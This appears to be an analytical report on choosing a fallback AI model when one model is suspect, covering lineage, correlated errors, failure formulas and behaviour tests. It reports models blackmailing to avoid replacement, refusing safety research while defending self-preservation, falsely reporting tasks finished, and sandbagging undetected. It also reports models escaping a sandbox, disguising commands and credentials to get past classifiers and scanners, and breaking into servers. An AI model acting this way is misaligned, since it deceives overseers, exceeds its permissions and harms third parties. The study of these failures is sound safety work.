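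Ai2 filtered the teachers' reasoning before training on it, removing examples that mentioned other model developers and those whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such filters make sense for a product that shouldn't identify itself as another developer's, but they also remove an easy clue to a model's lineage. A model trained on filtered data may have inherited just as much from its teacher as one that calls itself by the teacher's name.

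Outside models also influenced which web pages Olmo 3 was trained on. Ai2 trained a small program to rate pages by quality, using examples of good text that included OpenHermes and UltraChat, two collections written largely by OpenAI's models, and WildChat, which contains people's conversations with ChatGPT. Pages that resembled a chatbot's answers probably scored well, so the filter may have favoured AI-written pages. *Olmo 3* doesn't estimate how many it let through. Even where people wrote the pages, choosing data with a model's help can pass on a trait, as Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiments showed.

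Olmo 3's lineage looks complicated because Ai2 documented it. OpenAI's system card for Astra names no teacher, but that is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. A rule that disqualified every model with a known outside teacher would reward developers for not disclosing teachers. Assessors should treat an undocumented stage of training as one with unknown teachers, and count it against the candidate.

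### Models trained only on old text

Developers could keep AI-written text out of a model's pretraining data by using only text older than AI. Researchers have built several such "vintage" models, mainly to study how language models learn. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion weights. Its base model was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, according to Willison's (2026) piece of the same name.

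The chat version is less isolated. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the developers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. The judge is therefore part of the chat version's lineage. The card doesn't name the judge, but it was almost certainly a modern model, since a model that needs training to follow instructions would be a poor judge of whether others follow them.

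Even with a clean lineage, talkie would be useless as a fallback for most work, because it knows nothing of computers. But investigators could use its vintage base model to test whether a suspect model's training caused its fault. They would give the base model the same reinforcement learning, with ordinary programs as graders. If it developed the same fault, it could not have inherited that fault from AI-written text, which would be good evidence that the training produces the fault by itself. The absence of a fault would be weaker evidence, since a small model with no knowledge of computers might never get far enough in the training to misbehave.

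### Similar misbehaviour across companies

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behaviour under pressure. In one scenario, the model manages email for an invented company. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

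The researchers concluded that the consistency "suggests this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A customer who left Claude Opus 4 over behaviour like this would have gained little by switching to another model in that list.

Anthropic stressed that the scenarios deliberately limited the models' choices, so the rates don't measure how often the models would blackmail in ordinary use. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was a test. An artificial set-up that pushes every model toward the same act could make the models look more alike than they are.

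A model's developer was also a poor predictor of how often the model blackmailed. OpenAI's o3 blackmailed in 9 percent of runs, while the same company's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because o3 often misunderstood the original scenario and the researchers gave it an adapted one. But it suggests that a customer might have gained more by choosing a different kind of model from the same developer than by changing developers.

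Reward hacking is stronger evidence that faults recur across developers, because its cause is better understood. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all shown signs of reward hacking or reward-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking in almost any environment. Developers who train their models in the same way can therefore produce this fault without copying one another.

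None of these comparisons fully separates faults that recur because models are trained in similar ways from faults passed from one model to another, since most of the models were probably trained on some of one another's outputs. An emergency fallback has to be judged on both risks. If the suspect model's fault is a kind of reward hacking, a rival trained against similar graders may have the same fault, even if it was not derived from the suspect model or trained on its outputs.

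### Shared mistakes

Ordinary mistakes are easier to compare across many models than misbehaviour is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

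| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) raised the agreement rate by 13.5 points, about six times as much. In the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added only 5.0 points, while sharing a company added 6.6 and sharing a basic design added another 7.6.

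Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22 percent of the total, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87 percent agreement). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close is hard to explain unless one model was built from the other or both had a common source.

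An assessor could use the same comparison to look for undisclosed relatives of a suspect model. It needs only the two models' answers, which any customer can collect, while the tests for shared weights in an earlier section need access to the weights. It would detect near-copies much more reliably than distant students.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

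κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. If they actually do so on 91 percent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway from independence to complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

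The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, to exclude the effects of distillation. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. Distillation may still explain part of the trend, because some developers distil other developers' models, as the documentation of Olmo 3 shows.

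Wrong answer keys may also exaggerate the overlap. Some questions on the Helm leaderboard have wrong official answers. When two models both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as making the same error. These cases make up a larger share of the best models' recorded mistakes than of weaker models' mistakes.

More importantly, these studies use wrong quiz answers to show that models from different developers have similar gaps in knowledge and reasoning. They don't measure how often a dangerous disposition in one model, such as a willingness to break into another company's servers, comes with the same disposition in a second model.

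The results apply more directly to models that check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that resemble them. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. An assessor who uses an AI judge to vet a fallback model should pick a judge whose mistakes differ from the fallback's, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

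### The formula for joint failure

A common-cause failure occurs when supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. Software engineers once hoped to prevent such failures by having separate teams write the same program, expecting them to make different mistakes.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that theory in 1986. Students at two universities, working from the same specification without cooperating, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some students had made the same logical mistake on a difficult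 part of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same unusual inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on case x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both versions fail on that case is θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

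The first term is how often separately written versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, and it can't be negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as the first term implies.

Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and a version fails with probability 0.02 on the easy kind and 0.18 on the hard kind. The mean is 0.10, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.10² = 0.010. Both probabilities are 0.08 from the mean, so the variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, and the true rate is 0.010 + 0.0064 = 0.0164. Averaging the squares of the two probabilities gives the same result, (0.0004 + 0.0324) ÷ 2 = 0.0164.

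In an emergency the suspect model has already failed, so what matters is the chance that the fallback fails on the same case. Here that chance is 0.0164 ÷ 0.10 = 0.164, compared with 0.10 if the models failed independently. In the earlier hypothetical emergency, running a fallback was worthwhile if the probability of a shared fault was below 0.175. If that probability were 0.164, running the fallback would be just barely worthwhile. If investigators then learned that the failure involved the hard kind of case, the probability would rise to 0.18 and running the fallback would no longer be worthwhile.

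The gap is wider when failures are rare and concentrated in a few cases. Suppose that both models have a failure probability of 0.5 on the same 1 percent of cases and 0.001 on the rest. Each model's average failure rate is about 0.6 percent, so if failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0036 percent of cases. They actually both fail on 0.25 percent, about 70 times as many. When the suspect model fails, the fallback has a 42 percent chance of failing on the same case. Both models could score almost perfectly on a short test and still be poor substitutes for each other in the rare conditions that cause emergencies.

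For AI models, a hard case might be a task whose tools are broken, or one that a model can finish only by breaking a rule. Nobody has measured θ for such cases, so these numbers are only illustrative. The formula also assumes that the two models were developed separately. If the fallback was trained on the suspect model's outputs, they may fail together even more often than the formula predicts.

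The formula treats both teams as drawn from the same pool, with the same hard cases. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to teams that use different methods:

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if one tends to fail where the other does well. Suppose method A fails with probability 0.02 on half the cases and 0.18 on the other half, while method B has those probabilities reversed. Each method fails 10 percent of the time on average, but both fail together at a rate of only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, well below the 0.010 expected if their failures were independent.

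This is a good reason to choose a fallback model based on how it was trained rather than who developed it. If the suspect model learned to exploit automated graders, a model trained with little reinforcement learning may be safer than a rival's model trained with as much as the suspect model. Such differences may be hard to find among leading models, because companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and compete on the same tests.

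### What partial independence is worth

Another developer's model may still be better than a relative of the suspect model. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not calculate reliability as if separate versions failed independently, but not that they should give up on separate versions. In the first example above, a fallback with a 16 percent chance of failing on the same case is much better than the suspect model, which has already failed on it.

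The improvement has to outweigh the difficulty of switching developers. A customer may have spent years fitting its instructions and software to one developer's models and learning where they go wrong. Another developer's model may not follow those instructions as intended, or may make mistakes that staff don't know to look for. It may also need new legal and security reviews.

Suppose the invented customer can choose between an older model from the same developer and a rival's model. As before, a shared fault would lead to harm costing $2,000 million with probability 0.2. The other figures, in millions of dollars, are:

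| | Older model, same developer | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a shared fault | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm from a shared fault | 60 | 20 |
| Expected unrelated harm | 5 | 15 |
| Outage loss averted | 70 | 50 |
| Net benefit | 5 | 15 |

The rival's model is the better choice because its lower chance of sharing the fault reduces expected harm by 40, which outweighs the 30 lost by switching to it. If investigators found that it had been trained on the suspect model's answers and raised its probability of sharing the fault from 0.05 to 0.10, its expected harm would rise to 40 and its net benefit would fall to −5. The older model would then be the better choice, even though it would still be more likely to share the fault.

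The customer can make moving to the rival's model less disruptive by routinely sending it a small part of its work before anything goes wrong. Its staff would then have already adapted the instructions and seen the model's usual mistakes. If that cut the unrelated harm to 8 and raised the loss averted to 65, the rival's model would be worth running even at the higher probability, with a net benefit of 17.

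## Behaviour tests and the record in service

A customer that sends some of its work to a fallback model in advance also sees how the model behaves. The conduct criterion relies on this evidence and on the developer's own tests. The argument is that a model that has behaved well so far will probably behave well when it takes over from a suspect model. This holds only if the tests and monitoring could have revealed misbehaviour, the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and its new work resembles the work it has already done.

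### Conduct across generations

Older or weaker models can behave worse than newer, stronger ones. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning it acted more reliably as its developer and users intended. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more worrying than either Claude model in the tests, and would give detailed instructions for making drugs and bioweapons. GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored to ChatGPT that August, was the oldest of the group.

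The other half of the exercise had more mixed results. OpenAI (2025) found that o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. Sonnet 4 behaved better on these tests than Opus 4, the stronger Claude model. o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models did, but its results on the scheming tests were among the worst. It might therefore have been a reasonable fallback if the emergency involved failed safeguards, but a poor one if it involved misbehaviour learned in training. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better.

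More recent results do not support a simple rule either. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures, but Anthropic reports that it is less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Newer models often behave better because developers keep working on the problem, but Mythos 5 did slightly worse in Anthropic's behaviour tests than the older Mythos Preview.

OpenAI had a clearer failure in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

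Even when a new model behaves better, the old one may be easier to supervise. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without being detected.

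In an invented example, an older model misbehaves 10 times in a million tasks and a monitor catches 90 percent of the cases, so one gets through. A newer model misbehaves only 5 times in a million tasks, but the monitor catches 70 percent of the cases, so an average of 1.5 get through. The older model is therefore safer while the monitor is running, but more dangerous without it.

*GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong post, objects to developers drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from how often it gets flagged on mundane tasks. The objection seems right about a model's deeper goals, but a fallback mostly does mundane tasks, so how often it misbehaves on them is still worth knowing.

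### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by a significant margin, and that it probably also posed more risk from misalignment than any of the company's earlier models (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, LessWrong).

The test results mostly support the first claim. Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, and that deception-related behaviour also fell by more than half. There was at least one important exception. When testers gave the model a conversation in which it had apparently already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

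According to *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Mythos Preview rarely took reckless actions, but those it did take tended to do more damage than those of weaker models. In one case, a researcher asked an earlier version to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic adds that people use the model more autonomously than any before it, which gives it more chances to do harm unobserved.

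*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because novices aren't hired for the hardest climbs. By the earlier formula, a model that misbehaves half as often but does five times the damage each time has two and a half times the expected harm. Good conduct alone is therefore not enough to qualify a model as a fallback.

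A developer may also have judged one model's risk by comparing it with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying traits. This comparison is a sensible way to assess a new release, but it would no longer support using Opus 5 as Fable 5's fallback if Fable 5 had to stop because it had misbehaved.

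### The British sabotage tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages and the tool outputs, so the setting looked like a real coding session.

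The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work involved, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For example, a model might be asked to write training data that would make AI models less likely to resist being replaced. A model disposed against that aim could secretly write bad data.

None of the models did anything that the researchers judged to be sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of them concluded that all were false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused openly, sometimes arguing that a model's self-preservation was valid and worth keeping. When they worked alone, they also frequently used the tool for reporting a finished task without having attempted the task.

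An open refusal is far safer than sabotage, but it makes a fallback model less useful. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a request outside the tests, when one of the institute's researchers asked it to format text describing the study's scenarios, because this would have assisted research involving deception. A company that depended on a model for safety research would want to discover such refusals before an emergency.

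Souly and colleagues also checked whether the models suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5 percent of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 36.3 percent when it reasoned. For Opus 4.5 the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence about what it suspected.

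To measure how well models could tell tests from real use, the researchers took records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. The models identified the test much more reliably in the sabotage scenarios, often pointing out that the work was unusually sensitive. Even in a simulation with more convincing surroundings, a request to alter an AI's values wouldn't look like everyday programming.

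### What a clean test is worth

If a model can recognise a test, it may behave well only for the test, much as a sandbagging model hides its abilities. Suppose investigators put the probability that a fallback has the suspect model's fault at 0.3. They then test it, and it passes. If a sound model always passes and a faulty one passes with probability q, the new probability is

P(fault, given a pass) = 0.3q ÷ (0.3q + 0.7)

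If a faulty model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the fallback is faulty to about 0.08. This is well below the limit of 0.175 from the earlier invented case, so the fallback may run. If a faulty model would recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.28 and the fallback must stay off. In this example, a pass is enough only if a faulty model would fail at least about half the time.

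Nobody knows q for a real fault. Souly and colleagues note that a model that mentions testing often goes on to do the task and later reasons as though the situation were real, so suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behaviour tests that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

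Short tests have another weakness. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent. During that time, a team ran about a dozen kinds of assessment, which included replaying a week of real coding requests, searching for hidden abilities and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

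The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because the behaviour was rare, the automated tester struggled to fake very long sessions, and the deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. A developer that waits until an emergency to test its fallback model should expect to miss the same kinds of problem, because it would face a similar deadline, probably with a less prepared team.

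### What a clean record proves

Months of ordinary use provide many more chances to see a rare failure. As with the repeated hacking attempts earlier, the probability of no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

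(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After a model has been used 300 times without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. After a million uses without a failure, the bound is three in a million. A fallback that handled a million tasks a day could still fail about three times a day, which might be fine for sorting mail but unacceptable for running a power grid.

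The same formula gives the amount of use needed to discover a rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found that versions of Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions (single responses), and shared confidential information through publicly accessible web pages in less than 0.0002 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.01 percent of completions, an assessor needs about 30,000 completions. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.0002 percent, the assessor needs about 1.5 million.

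The bound also depends on monitoring. If people notice a fraction d of the failures, it becomes 3/(dn). With monitoring that catches one failure in ten, a million apparently clean uses support a bound of 30 in a million. The uses may not be independent, either. If one customer sends the same kind of invoice 100,000 times, the record is evidence that the model can handle that kind of invoice, but it is little evidence about other tasks. OpenAI gave a similar caution in Astra's system card in September, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

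Evidence about other models can also reduce confidence in a model's record, even when that record hasn't changed. When Anthropic assessed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests.

### How an emergency changes the conditions

The 3/n rule holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, but a fallback model takes over the suspect model's work, which may differ from its own. Suppose the fallback is an older model that has completed 300,000 tasks without a serious incident, of which only 300 were long jobs it did alone. The upper bound on its rate of serious incidents is one in 100,000 for all tasks, but only one in 100 for long jobs. If it takes over 10,000 long jobs a day, its record can't rule out 100 serious incidents a day.

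Outages and missing access can cause problems for a fallback, as can tasks it has rarely seen. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked the access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its work. If a command failed, for instance, it might look for an indirect way to run the same code. When the classifier that approved its commands went down, the model tried unsuccessfully to get past the classifier by disguising its commands.

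A rushed switch to another model is likely to produce these conditions. Passwords may not carry over, tools may be built for the previous model's format, and overloaded services may stop responding. A fallback could have an excellent record partly because its tools normally worked. The customer can reduce this risk by rehearsing the switch and by telling the fallback to stop and report when something is missing.

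Users may also give the fallback more computing power to make up for its lower ability. In the tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort reasoning. The fallback's record may therefore not cover how it behaves with, for example, ten times its usual computing power. People who misused the suspect model will also have a reason to attack the fallback once it is the strongest model they can access.

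### The model together with its safeguards

After the July attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, the software that connects it to tools. OpenAI has not published the rates. With a hundredfold reduction in July, about seven agents would have broken into Hugging Face instead of about 700, if each had acted independently. But the agents shared their methods, so the real effect could have been larger or smaller.

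The finding means an assessor has to judge the model together with its safeguards, since the same weights can be acceptable in one setting and dangerous in another. A business that reaches a model through the API usually writes its own system prompt and may use its own harness, so it can't assume from this result that its version will give the same protection as ChatGPT.

Monitors can catch some of what remains. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate somewhat overstates how well the monitor works in general, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. It might miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

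Older models do not necessarily get these improvements. When OpenAI released Astra, it began monitoring all customers' tool use with that model for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. The announcement did not extend the monitoring to older models. If OpenAI moved customers from Astra to Sol without extending it, they would lose this safeguard while switching to a model that misbehaves more often. OpenAI would also waste Sol's main advantage, which is that its reasoning is easier to monitor.

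A developer can update a classifier, system prompt or monitor without changing an old model's weights, but any resistance to attack that the model learned in training stays the same. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. To use an older model as a fallback, OpenAI would need to test that model against jailbreaks found after its release. It would then have to test the model together with its updated safeguards, because a system prompt written for the new model may not work as well on the old one.

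The safeguards may also depend on the suspect model. If that model reviews the fallback's actions, switching it off removes the reviewer. If it graded the fallback's safety tests, those results need checking. In the British study, Sonnet 4.5 was both the simulator and one of the models tested. This was harmless there but would be a problem if Sonnet 4.5 were the suspect. A fallback plan should therefore name a replacement for every model the safeguards use.

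### How a paused model returned to use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was withdrawn from service and later reinstated. The model, which disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős's in May, works alone for very long periods. OpenAI's tests before release missed some of its behaviour, which emerged only when a limited number of staff used it.

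In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, although the task's public instructions called for posting them to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as its program ran.

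OpenAI paused the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them. Since each step might look harmless by itself, OpenAI added a monitor that followed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session. It also gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done.

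OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

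This is better evidence than a clean score on a standard test, because it concerns the actual fault and safeguards. It is still thin, because OpenAI was judging its own model and didn't publish the number of replays or the share of bad actions it caught. Several weeks without an observed incident are reassuring only if the company would have noticed one. On July 20, the day it published the account, its staff realised that agents in its tests had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier.

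Investigators could use the same replay method to choose a fallback. They would put each candidate, with the safeguards it will have in service, into the recorded situations in which the suspect model misbehaved. Because these situations come from real use, the candidate should be less likely to recognise them as tests. If it completed 50 independent replays without misbehaving, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in situations of that kind would be about 6 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 replays without misbehaviour, and a new emergency may not have produced that many situations to replay.
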